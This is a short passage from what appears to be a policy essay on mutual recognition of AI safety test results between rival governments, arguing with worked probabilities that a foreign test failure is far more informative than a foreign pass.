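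A remaining risk of 2.3 per cent is far too high for dangers of this size. Two independent passes would still leave a risk of about one in 200, and shared blind spots could make the true figure several times larger. No government should let a rival's favourable report replace its own work here, so the draft clause does not require this.

A foreign failure is much more useful than a foreign pass. On the same figures, the test fails 80 of the 100 dangerous models and 45 of the 900 safe ones, so a model that fails has a 64 per cent chance (80/125) of being dangerous. The figure stays the same even if the institute ignores half its results, because it still fails only models that failed the test. A government also has little reason to invent bad news about its own companies. Rivals could therefore act on each other's failures long before they trusted each other's passes. The hard part would be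 persuading a government to report a failure that might keep one of its own industry's products off the market.
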